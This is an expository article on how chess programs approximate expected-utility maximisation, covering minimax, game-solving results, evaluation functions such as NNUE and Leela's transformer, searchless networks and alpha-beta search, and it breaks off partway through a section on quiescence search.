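# Approximating expected-utility maximisation with limited computation

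## Expected-utility maximisation and why it is rarely computed exactly

Expected-utility maximisation is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics, statistics and much of artificial intelligence. An agent lists its possible actions and works out how likely each outcome is under each action. It then multiplies each probability by the outcome's utility, which is how much the agent values that outcome, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. No computer that anyone knows how to build could complete this calculation for a problem the size of chess. Chess programs still play far better than any human because their designers have replaced each part of the calculation with a substitute that takes less computation. Chess is convenient for studying these substitutes because its rules are exact, the goal is known, and game results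 show how well a substitute works.

### The rule

Write $P(s\mid a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $s$, and $U(s)$ for the utility of $s$, a number for how much the agent wants it. The rule picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid a)\,U(s),$$

where "arg max" means the action at which the sum is largest. Suppose a chess player values a win at 1, a draw at ½ and a loss at 0. She has three moves to consider, and she puts her chances of a win, a draw and a loss after each as follows:

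- Attack (0.50, 0.10, 0.40): 0.50 × 1 + 0.10 × ½ + 0.40 × 0 = 0.55
- Build up slowly (0.25, 0.70, 0.05): 0.25 × 1 + 0.70 × ½ + 0.05 × 0 = 0.60
- Force a draw (0, 1, 0): 0 × 1 + 1 × ½ + 0 × 0 = 0.50

She should build up slowly. If only a win would get her the tournament prize, so that a draw was worth 0, the same probabilities would give the attack an expected utility of 0.50 and the slow build-up 0.25.

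With utilities of 1, ½ and 0, chess players call the expected utility of a game the expected score: the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. The Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players, turns expected scores into differences between ratings. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}.$$

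A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of about 0.91. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a player who scores 0.55 against opponents who all have the same rating is about 35 points stronger than they are. Elo ratings are calculated from results between players, so they measure strength relative to other players and don't directly measure how far anyone is from perfect play.

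### From one choice to many

Most choices lead on to further choices, and then the chance of a good final outcome depends on what the agent will do later. A policy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, in every position. The value of a state is the expected utility obtained from that state on, given how play continues. Backward induction finds the best achievable values by starting at the end. In a final state, $V(s)=U(s)$. One step earlier,

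$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

and repeating this step carries the values back to the present. The best policy comes free with the values: in each state, take the action that achieved the maximum. Textbooks often credit the method to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's early paper on chess, wrongly according to MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess*, which traces it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1953.

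In a two-player game the next state also depends on the opponent, so the formula calls for a probability for each possible reply. Minimax settles the matter by assumption and puts all the probability on the reply that is worst for the agent. The calculation then takes a maximum at the agent's turns and a minimum at the opponent's, and the number that comes out, the minimax value, is the result of the position when both sides play perfectly. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set out how a machine could do this. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, worked through a case two plies deep (a ply is one move by one side). White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and a number scores each of the nine resulting positions from White's side. Black's best replies hold White to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly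 Solved*, compresses the recursion to a single line by always scoring from the side to move:

$$V(p)=\max_m\; -V(p\cdot m),$$

where $p\cdot m$ is the position after move $m$. What is good for one player is equally bad for the other, hence the minus sign. A player who follows minimax gets at least the minimax value against anyone, though perhaps less than a bolder player would get from an opponent who makes mistakes.

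Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and its draw rules ensure that every game ends, so every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Shannon described this as an existence theorem, since it gives no practical way of finding out which. He imagined two players of unlimited intellect who sit down, look at the pieces, and then either agree a draw or have one player resign. Such players have logical omniscience, meaning that they know every logical consequence of their beliefs without having to compute them. Most formal theories of rational choice make the same assumption. Anyone who knows the rules of chess has all the information needed to determine the value of the opening position and lacks only the computation.

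### The size of the calculation in chess

Shannon also estimated how much computation that would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black make roughly $10^3$ continuations, and a game of 40 such pairs makes $10^{120}$. Shannon calculated that a machine working through one complete line of play every microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. His assumptions imply a figure nearer $10^{106}$ years, but the difference has no practical importance.

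Counting lines of play overstates the work, because different move orders often reach the same position and a program with enough memory needs to evaluate that position only once. Shannon estimated that there are roughly $10^{43}$ positions. At a billion positions a second, visiting each one once would still take about $3\times10^{26}$ years. He also considered a "dictionary" listing the right move for every position, and rejected it for the same reason.

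A large number of possible moves does not prove that a game is hard to play perfectly, however. In nim, two players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon cites an exact test for it, in which a player writes the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play; otherwise that player can force a win. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) are therefore lost for the player to move. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel notes that a nim game of moderate size has more possible moves than chess, yet anyone can play it perfectly with pencil and paper. Nobody has found a similar test for chess, and Shannon guessed that nobody ever would, because its rules are too arbitrary and complicated.

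### What people have solved

Solving a game means establishing its value under perfect play. There are three kinds of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the starting position, without a strategy for achieving it. For example, the first player can win Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, but nobody knows how on large boards. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the value from the starting position. A strong solution gives the value and a strategy for every position that legal moves can reach.

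*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) reports a weak solution of checkers, which has about $5\times10^{20}$ positions, and shows that perfect play leads to a draw. In a project begun in 1989, the team ran backward induction over all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces and compressed the results into a 237-gigabyte database. They also searched forward from the opening for lines of play that reached this database. The forward search examined only about $10^{14}$ positions, because a proof that Black can draw needs just one adequate Black move in each position, along with every White reply. However, if the opponent blunders, the proof may not contain the winning reply.

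Even this exact result relied heavily on approximation. The team's playing program, Chinook, produced rough scores for positions. The researchers first outlined a proof by treating every score above some threshold as a win and every score below its negative as a loss. They then raised the threshold in steps until only genuine wins and losses counted.

The result for Othello is less settled. Takizawa (2023) claimed in *Othello is Solved* to have weakly solved the standard 8×8 game, again as a draw. Othello has an estimated $10^{28}$ positions and $10^{58}$ possible games. Takizawa picked out 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares whose values would together prove the result. To confirm those values, he solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, using a modified version of the Othello program Edax. The program searched about $1.5\times10^{18}$ positions in total.

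When the preprint appeared, the blog Computational Complexity (2023) cautioned that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified it. A Japanese explainer, *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), gave the same warning the following March. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read Takizawa's changes to the code and approved them in ernest's forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), but this checked only one component and did not repeat the computation. Takizawa published the code and raw results so others could repeat it, but nobody seems to have done so independently. The claim is probably right, but it deserves less confidence than the checkers result, parts of which the Alberta team had independently verified.

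A strong solution of Othello seems infeasible. Takizawa tried to list every reachable position on a 6×6 board and ran out of storage after more than $4\times10^{12}$ positions. He proposed a compromise, the semi-strong solution, which covers every position that can arise while at least one player makes no mistakes. A program with such a solution can exploit any mistake its opponent makes, without storing positions that arise only after both players have made mistakes.

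Chess has exact solutions only near the end of the game. A tablebase stores the result of every position with a given number of pieces, kings included, computed by backward induction from checkmate. revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, announced that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had finished the first free seven-piece set. There are about $4.2\times10^{14}$ seven-piece positions, roughly one in $10^{28}$ of Shannon's total.

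There are about $3.8\times10^{16}$ eight-piece positions, and public tables cover only some of them. Lichess's *Op1* describes a set of tables that Marc Bourzutschky generated and the site now offers. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture. Every move therefore leads to another position of the same kind or, by a capture, into the seven-piece tables, so the set can be computed without first computing the remaining eight-piece endings. The set takes up 63 tebibytes and covers 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that arise in actual games, which suggests that players meet only a small part of the legal positions.

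Lichess considers the full set of eight-piece chess tablebases some way off. De Man, who posts as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, has written a program that could in principle generate the set on ordinary hardware, but he does not expect anyone to finish before the end of 2030. In the same thread, Koistinen (2026) estimated that it would take about three years of computing with 150 large disks. De Man replied that this was much too optimistic. The set has 2,520 separate tables and needs about two petabytes of storage, and he would expect the job to take many decades on a single machine.

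### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory provides evidence about every possible method, not only the ones people have tried. It measures how the work grows with the size of the problem, so it does not apply to one fixed board. An 8×8 board has finitely many positions, and a large enough table would answer any question in one lookup. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n\*n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N*, therefore considered chess on a board of any size. Deciding who wins from a given position in this generalised game is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in time $2^{p(n)}$, where $p$ is a polynomial. No method that is right about every position on every board can avoid exponential growth in running time. The proof does not need knights, as The Chess Variant Pages' *Complexity of Large Variants*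 remarks, but it does need games of unlimited length. If the rules cap the number of moves, as the fifty-move draw rule in effect does, the problem drops into PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in their size.

Similar results hold for planning under uncertainty. When the agent always sees the current state, backward induction takes time polynomial in the number of states, but this is still infeasible with $10^{43}$ states. Hidden states make planning harder because the plan must cover every sequence of observations the agent might make. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning with hidden state over a finite horizon, meaning a limited number of steps ahead, is PSPACE-complete. Every known exact method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that the problem is undecidable when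 the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether some plan reaches a given level of expected utility.

These theorems are about exact answers on the hardest instances as the size grows without limit. They do not rule out a program that finds a nearly best move in most of the positions that come up on an ordinary board. Even in the undecidable case, a good approximation can be possible. Suppose a planner discounts the future, so that a reward counts for a little less with each step of delay. The exact question remains undecidable, but the planner can get arbitrarily close to the best plan by ignoring everything beyond the point where the remaining rewards add up to less than the allowed error. The theorems also do not guarantee that a good approximation exists for any particular game, and people found out that one exists for chess only by building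 programs.

### What a practical system has to replace

The recursion for $V(s)$ asks for several things that a real machine cannot supply in a game like chess, and each needs a substitute:

- Exact values, which the rules provide only at the end of the game. A program that stops earlier uses an evaluation function, a fast estimate of a position's value made without searching further.
- The sum over all futures. Search covers some of them, either every line down to a limited depth or a sample of lines that run further.
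- The probabilities of the opponent's replies. Minimax assumes the worst reply; other programs use a model of how the opponent plays, and in games with hidden cards they must also estimate the current state.
- The maximum over all actions. A program may examine only the moves that look promising, or simply play the move that a learned policy ranks first.
- Time, which the formula leaves out altogether. A machine on a clock has to decide which computations are worth doing and when to stop (metareasoning), and its designer may care less about any single move than about bounded optimality, the property of a program that does at least as well as any other its machine could run.

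## Evaluation functions: estimating the value of a position

When a program stops searching before the end of the game, it uses its evaluation function's estimate of the position in place of the final result. Since 1950, evaluation functions have grown from one-line formulas to neural networks with hundreds of millions of parameters. Their output has also changed, from an advantage counted in pawns to something close to an expected score.

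### Shannon's weighted sum

Shannon scored a position by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight:

$$f = 200\,\Delta_K + 9\,\Delta_Q + 5\,\Delta_R + 3\,(\Delta_B+\Delta_N) + \Delta_P - \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_D+\Delta_S+\Delta_I) + \tfrac{1}{10}\Delta_M$$

Each $\Delta$ is White's count of something minus Black's. $K, Q, R, B, N$ and $P$ stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend, and $M$ stands for legal moves. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop and an extra pawn, White's material advantage is 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. If White also has one more isolated pawn and eight fewer legal moves than Black, the total is 1 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and Black is slightly better. The king's weight of 200 exceeds everything else combined, so the formula covers checkmate without a separate rule.

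Shannon offered the formula as an illustration. The smaller weights were his own rough estimates, and he thought every principle behind them probably had a counterexample. He also restricted the formula to quiet positions. When White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula puts White nine points ahead, but only until Black's next move. Shannon preferred to play out such exchanges before applying the formula, rather than add terms to describe them.

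An exact evaluation function for chess would need only three values, for won, drawn and lost positions. Shannon's function has a nearly continuous range, which he thought was right. Between players who never make mistakes, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one, but real players find it easy to win with an extra queen and hard to win with an extra pawn. A useful evaluation therefore reflects how likely a fallible player is to get the result that perfect play would give, which the minimax value leaves out.

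### NNUE: a network built for small changes

Programmers spent decades refining hand-written sums of this kind. IBM's Deep Blue used one when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and *PAWN* (2026) describes how later engines followed its example. In 2018, Yu Nasu introduced their eventual replacement, the efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), for shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish, the open-source chess program that usually wins computer championships, adopted NNUE in 2020.

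The original design has a very large input but does very little computation on it. Each input is a yes-or-no statement about a king and one other piece, such as "White's king is on g1 and there is a black knight on e4". According to ICE Industrial AI's *NNUE*, there are 40,960 inputs for each king (64 king squares × 10 kinds of other piece × 64 squares for that piece), or 81,920 in all. At most 30 of the inputs for each king are true at once, because a board holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

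Every input $i$ has a column of 256 weights, $w_i$. The first layer adds up the columns of the true inputs, plus a constant column $c$, and stores the result in what programmers call the accumulator:

$$h = c + \sum_{i\ \text{true}} w_i.$$

When a knight moves, one statement about each king stops being true and another becomes true. The program doesn't need to add up 30 columns again, because

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - w_{\text{old square}} + w_{\text{new square}}.$$

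A capture removes one more column. A king move changes every statement about that king, so the program recalculates that whole half of the accumulator. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that the two halves together hold 512 numbers, which pass through two layers of 32 units to produce a single score. These later layers need about 17,000 multiplications, although the network's first layer has over ten million weights. According to Stockfish's FAQ, an evaluation takes less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor, which leaves time to search many more positions.

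The inputs have changed since. Stockfish 14 counted the kings among the pieces, which brought the total to 45,056 inputs for each side, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. In September 2026 Stockfish 19 removed some of these as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. It also dropped a second, smaller network that earlier versions had used for some positions, because that network evaluated some of them poorly. The developers report that the release as a whole gained up to 44 Elo over version 18.

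A network also needs examples to learn from, and nobody has exact values for ordinary middlegame positions. The Stockfish developers train on hundreds of billions of positions and take the target scores from a network used by Leela Chess Zero, a rival open-source engine. Leela's network is far larger and slower, and it learned from games that Leela played against itself. Stockfish's network therefore approximates the estimates of Leela's network with much less computation. Where Leela's network misjudges a type of position, the training data will contain the same error.

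### From scores to probabilities

The network's output is in internal units with no fixed meaning. To give users something they can interpret, the Stockfish developers fit a curve to the results of games. For an internal score $x$,

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+e^{(a-x)/b}},\qquad P(\text{loss})=\frac{1}{1+e^{(a+x)/b}},$$

and the remaining probability goes to a draw. The parameter $a$ is the score at which the side ahead wins half its games, and $b$ controls how gradually the probability rises around that point. Both depend on how much material is left. *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer* gives the counting rule: a pawn is 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, for both sides together. A full board counts 78, and trading queens and a pawn each brings it down to 58.

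Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records the fit of 1 September 2026, which used 109 million positions from about two million games between recent versions of Stockfish. Stockfish's *WDL model* describes the procedure. A script counts how often each combination of result, move number, material and score occurred, and a second script finds the parameters that best match the counts. At a material count of 58 the fit gives $a = 304$ and $b \approx 60.6$. Stockfish then displays $x/304$, so that +1.00 means an even chance of winning:

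| Displayed score | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.50 |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| +1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 0.96 |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.00 |

Almost all of the change in the estimated probability of winning occurs between +0.50 and +1.50. The update lowered $a$ from 385, so a position that used to show about +0.78 now shows +1.00. It changes only the displayed scores and probabilities, not how Stockfish plays. An earlier update, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026), had raised $a$ from 377 to 385. Scores from Stockfish versions with different values of $a$ are therefore in different units.

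The probabilities also describe Stockfish against an equally strong Stockfish at a fast time limit. A user of *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a forum thread, noticed that the chess site uses a much flatter curve,

$$\text{Win\%}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}},$$

where $c$ is the displayed score in hundredths of a pawn. A score of +1.00 gives 59% on this curve, against Stockfish's expected score of 0.75. The thread's author wanted to know which curve was still valid. Both can be, because the value of a position depends on how play continues, and people waste more advantages than Stockfish does. A weaker opponent changes the curve again. If engines ever became perfect, the curve would turn into steps, with nothing left but certain wins, draws and losses.

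### When the order is enough

Does it matter that internal scores are not probabilities? For plain minimax it doesn't. Minimax only compares values, and for any strictly increasing function $g$,

$$\max(g(u),g(v)) = g(\max(u,v)),$$

with the same rule for minima. Applying $g$ to every evaluation changes the numbers in the search and leaves the chosen move alone. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo make the practical point that a chess program may rescale its evaluations in any way that keeps the moves in order.

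A change of scale that preserves the order of positions can still change which move has the higher average. Suppose one move leads with equal probability to a position at +6.00 or a position at 0.00, and another leads for certain to +2.00. In pawns, the first move averages +3.00 and looks better. In expected scores, it averages (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, while the second is worth more than 0.99. A minimax player would judge the first move by its worst outcome and choose the second on either scale. An agent that averages needs a scale on which the sizes of differences are meaningful. Only functions of the form $g(u)=\alpha u+\beta$, with $\alpha$ positive, preserve the ranking of averages in every case. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, averaged over many lines of play and, according to the Buffalo notes, measured positions by expected score.

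In Stockfish's case, even the order of positions can change, because the conversion to probabilities depends on material and so is not a single function $g$. In the September fit, an internal score of 300 corresponds to an expected score of 0.78 on a full board, 0.74 at a material count of 58 and 0.67 at a count of 17, the lowest count the fit covers. A position with 17 points of material needs an internal score of about 358 to match a full-board position at 300. If it scores between 300 and 358, it ranks above the full-board position by internal score but below it by expected score.

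That gap is about a fifth of a displayed pawn, but the positions a program compares in one search usually differ by only a few captures. If the players trade queens at a count of 58, the two scales disagree over a range of only six or seven internal units, about a fiftieth of a displayed pawn. This could change a close decision about whether to trade pieces, but the effect is probably small compared with the errors in the evaluation itself. The fit also describes only averages over positions with the same material and score.

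### Predicting the three results directly

Leela's network gives probabilities without a separate curve. Until July 2019 it produced only the expected score. Since then it has given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, as Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains. The post also explains that pawns are a poor unit because going from one pawn ahead to two usually decides the game, while going from ten to eleven changes nothing.

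Separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss are useful because very different positions can have the same expected score. The post gives a sample output of 39.5% wins, 32.4% draws and 28.1% losses, for an expected score of 0.557. A position with 11.4% wins and 88.6% draws has the same expected score and no risk of losing. For a player who needs a win and gets nothing from a draw, the first position is worth 0.395 and the second 0.114. A program that stores only the expected score has fixed the value of a draw at ½, and nobody can use that score alone to calculate what the position is worth to a player who values draws differently.

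In one drawn game from a 2020 championship match, Stockfish showed 0.00 from move 22 onwards. Leela estimated the chance of a draw at below one half until about move 50, with good winning chances for both sides. In another drawn game, Leela gave a near-certain draw from early on. One result per game can't establish which engine was better calibrated, but Leela's separate probabilities for a win, draw and loss distinguished a game that either side might win from a likely draw, which a score of 0.00 does not.

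Leela's current design, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, in which each part of the input can draw on information from every other part. The input has one entry for each of the 64 squares, recording what stands there now and what stood there in the seven previous positions. Geometric attention bias adjusts how strongly squares influence one another based on the whole position, because the distance between two squares matters less than whether a rook or bishop can move between them. The network outputs the probabilities of a win, draw and loss, and a policy. During training, the developers compare the probabilities with the results of self-play games, and the policy with how often Leela's search examined each move. The design added over 100 Elo to Leela's strength, and configurations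 using it have beaten Stockfish in major tournaments.

It needs far more computation than NNUE. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) trained an earlier version on 500 million games. That version has 243 million parameters and takes 12.8 billion arithmetic operations for each position, while the 2020 NNUE network takes roughly 36,000 operations after a quiet move.

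### Chess without search

With an exact evaluation function, a program could evaluate the position after each legal move and play the best one without searching further. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how close a network could come to this. They collected 10 million human games from Lichess and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which took the equivalent of about 8,900 days on one machine. They converted the resulting 15.3 billion scores into win percentages with the Lichess curve. Their largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, learned to predict the win percentage from a position and a move. To play, the program evaluates each legal move once and chooses the one with the highest predicted percentage.

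The network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games (a few minutes per player) against people on Lichess, which the researchers described as grandmaster level. In a tournament against other programs, it reached only 2299. The Stockfish setting that supplied its training scores was rated 2711 in the same tournament, so the network would be expected to score about 0.09 points per game against it. The researchers suggested several reasons for the gap between the network's two ratings: people resign lost games that a program would play on, people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings are poorly matched, and programs exploit tactical mistakes more reliably. Memorisation can't explain the network's strength, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training set.

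Later searchless networks are slightly stronger. On a scale where the 270-million-parameter network is rated 2299, Monroe and Chalmers' network is rated 2347 when it plays its policy's first choice and 2385 when it compares the values of the positions after each possible move. The first method uses about a thirtieth of the computation of Ruoss and colleagues' program. The 2026 *Chessformer* network reaches 2374 with its policy. Wizwand's benchmark page *Chess Playing Strength on Chess Tournament 200 games per pair (test)* lists the same network at 2466 when it compares values.

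Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to improve that policy further. They reasoned that it had learned to imitate a search, which differs from learning to play well without one, so they had it play itself without search and adjusted it according to the results. Their best version gained about 17 Elo, with a margin of error of 8, and scored 0.52 over 1,000 games against the original. They warn that the gain is partly luck, because they picked the best of many versions. In a comparison run, they trained the network on chess puzzles alone. Its accuracy on 100,000 test puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo. A likely reason is that every puzzle contains a winning move, while most positions in a game do not.

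Miłosz and colleagues also doubt the label "grandmaster". Lichess ratings run higher than ratings from over-the-board tournaments, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits. They found only one other record of play against a person, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which reports that Leela's network won all five games against a player rated above 2100. Someone rated 200 points above the opponent would win five decisive games in a row about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence for grandmaster strength, and "master" seems a fair description for now.

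Search still makes a good network much stronger. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an older Leela network was rated 2,292 using its policy alone, 2,418 using its values alone, and 2,858 with 400 searches per move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a larger gain for a small self-play network, from 1,658 using its policy alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

### Where evaluations go wrong

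A network without search struggles most clearly with long tactical sequences. Miłosz and colleagues tested the *Chessformer* network on positions with a forced checkmate, counting a position as solved only if every move in the sequence kept the mate. The network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, its policy ranked the correct move second. Miłosz and colleagues also cite work on a smaller Leela network whose middle layers had often identified the winning move before the final layer replaced it with a safer one.

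Another problem appears when a position is already won. Ruoss and colleagues grouped win percentages into 128 bands, and a mate in three and a mate in five both fall into the top one. Expected score alone can't separate them either, since both are worth 1. Because the program doesn't store its previous move, it can switch between winning plans until it makes a mistake or the game is drawn. The researchers therefore used Stockfish to pick the move when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%. Stockfish avoids the problem by giving positions that tablebases prove won a score near 200 and subtracting a hundredth for each ply it takes to reach them. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) notes that Leela has an additional output that predicts how many plies remain in the game.

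Even programs that search deeply can misjudge a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break through, however much extra material it has. The attacker can shuffle pieces for a hundred moves without losing anything, so searching further keeps finding positions with the same large advantage. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela built a fortress from a lost position. Stockfish's evaluation was +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and it stayed above +3 for over 100 moves, a level that normally means a win more than 99% of the time, but the game was a draw. Their network, without any search, gave a 76.3% chance of a draw and assigned 92.8% probability to the only move that held the position.

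In another of their examples, Leela advanced a black pawn and trapped a white rook that stood directly in front of a white pawn. Stockfish's evaluation took several more moves to turn against White. Monroe and Chalmers then removed the white pawn. This helps Black by a point in Shannon's count, but the network's expected score for Black fell from 0.67 to 0.56 because the rook could now escape.

The developers of Leela's networks chose these positions, so they are evidence that such failures happen, but not good evidence of how often. The failures also involve older versions of Stockfish. Version 18 adjusts its evaluations during a search according to patterns found in that search. Its developers say that this and other refinements help it evaluate fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, but they give no figures. A curve fitted to 109 million positions can be accurate on average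 and still be badly wrong about fortresses, because fortresses are too rare to shift the average.

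## Alpha-beta search: looking a limited distance ahead

A program depends less on its evaluation function if it looks ahead before applying it. A formula that overlooks a threatened queen does little harm when the search has already played out the capture. The simplest kind of search follows every line of play for $d$ plies, evaluates the positions at the end, and applies minimax to the scores. If $e(p)$ is the evaluation of position $p$ from the side of the player to move, the result is

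$$V_0(p)=e(p),\qquad V_d(p)=\max_m\;-V_{d-1}(p\cdot m).$$

Increasing $d$ generally gives better moves in chess, though not in every game, but it also takes more work. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, puts the average number of legal moves at about 35, so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by roughly 35. Eight plies give about $2\times10^{12}$ positions, which would take about 26 days to search at a million positions a second.

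Programs search much further ahead than this by using two kinds of shortcut. Exact shortcuts produce the same $V_d$ with less computation. With selective shortcuts, the program spends little or no time on moves that look unpromising, so it can miss the best move.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning is the main exact shortcut. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Alpha-Beta*, several researchers invented it independently from the 1950s onwards, and John McCarthy was among the earliest. It works because one good reply by the opponent is enough to reject a move.

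Suppose White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. The numbers below are scores in pawns from White's point of view, and the program works through them row by row, from left to right. It never evaluates the positions in brackets.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −3 | (+6) | (0) | at most −3 |
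| C | +3 | 0 | (+5) | at most 0 |

Black's best reply to A leaves White with +1. The first reply to B leaves White with −3, so B is worth −3 or less, and the program moves on. The first reply to C settles nothing, but the second shows that C is worth no more than 0. If $x$ and $y$ are the scores after the skipped replies to B, then

$$\max(1,\ \min(-3,x,y)) = 1$$

whatever $x$ and $y$ are. The program therefore chooses A after six evaluations instead of nine. It has an exact value for A, but only upper limits for B and C.

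In a deeper tree, both players have alternatives, so the program keeps two bounds. Alpha is the score White can already be sure of, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. In Marsland's three-ply example, White has moved, and the program has found a Black reply that holds White to 5. It then finds that White could answer a second Black reply with a move worth 6. Black would prefer the first reply, so the program skips White's other answers to the second.

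The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had examined B first, then C, then A, it would have had to evaluate all nine positions. If it had examined A first, as in the table, and had also tried Black's best reply to C before the others, it would have needed only five. In general, with $b$ moves in every position and the best one always first, the number of final positions falls from $b^d$ to

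$$b^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+b^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding $d/2$ up and down. Marsland credits the most elegant proof to Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*.

The formula has two large terms because the search has to prove two things. To show that White can get at least the minimax value, it must examine one good move at each of White's turns and every reply by Black. To show that White can get no more, it must examine every White move and one good reply to each. Each proof branches at only about half of the plies. The formula subtracts 1 because the two proofs share one line of play.

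With $b = 40$ moves per position and a depth of $d = 8$ plies, alpha-beta search at best examines only 5,119,999 of the 6.6 trillion final positions. In this best case, the number examined falls from $b^d$ to roughly $b^{d/2}$, so a program can search about twice as deep for the same work. The saving is much smaller when moves are searched in random order. For large $b$, the number examined then grows per ply by a factor proportional to $b/\ln b$ instead of $\sqrt b$.

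### Getting the moves in order

The program doesn't know the best move before it searches, so it uses shallower searches to guess. In iterative deepening, it searches to one ply, then two, then three, and so on until time runs out. At each depth, it starts with the moves that came out best in the previous search.

Repeating the shallow searches adds little time. With 35 moves per position and perfect move ordering, each round takes about $\sqrt{35}\approx 5.9$ times as long as the one before, so all the earlier rounds together add about 20% to the time of the last one. The program also has a reasonable move ready whenever its clock runs out.

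The program stores its results in a transposition table, a large table in memory of positions it has searched. Each entry holds the best move found, the score, the search depth, and whether the score is exact or only a bound. If a different order of moves leads to the same position, the program can reuse the entry instead of searching again.

Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured how well move ordering worked in three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello. In positions where some move allowed the program to stop early, the first move tried was good enough more than 90–95% of the time when the table could suggest a move. Near the end of the search, where the programs had to rely on general rules for ordering moves, the figure was about 90% in chess and checkers and 75% in Othello. Reusing results for repeated positions also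 made the smallest possible search four times smaller in chess at nine plies, and nine times smaller in checkers at 15.

Several chess programs had reported searches within 50% of the theoretical minimum, but Plaat and colleagues argued that the standard calculation set this minimum too high. When more than one move was good enough to end the search of a position, the calculation used whichever the program tried first, though another might take much less computation to verify. A sequence of checks, for example, leaves the opponent few replies.

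The size of the table also affects playing strength. The Stockfish developers tested this in games with four minutes per side and 2.4 seconds added per move. Cutting the table from 256 to 64 megabytes made no measurable difference, but cutting it to one megabyte lowered Stockfish's rating by about 95 Elo.

Alpha-beta pruning and iterative deepening leave $V_d$ unchanged. So does aspiration search, in which the program starts with narrow bounds around an estimated score and searches again if the true value falls outside them. The transposition table is exact in principle, with small exceptions in practice. An entry may come from a deeper search than the current one needs, or occasionally from a different position. A position's value can also depend on the moves that led to it, because chess has a draw by repetition.

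### Quiescence search and the horizon effect

Shannon wanted a program to play out exchanges of pieces before applying its evaluation function. Most programs do this with a quiescence search, which Chessprogramming Wiki's *Quiescence Search* describes as a more limited search at the end of the main one. In its basic form, it considers only captures. It replaces the evaluation $e(p)$ at the end of each line with

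$$q(p)=\max\Big(e(p),\ \max_{\text{captures } m} -q(p\cdot m)\Big).$$

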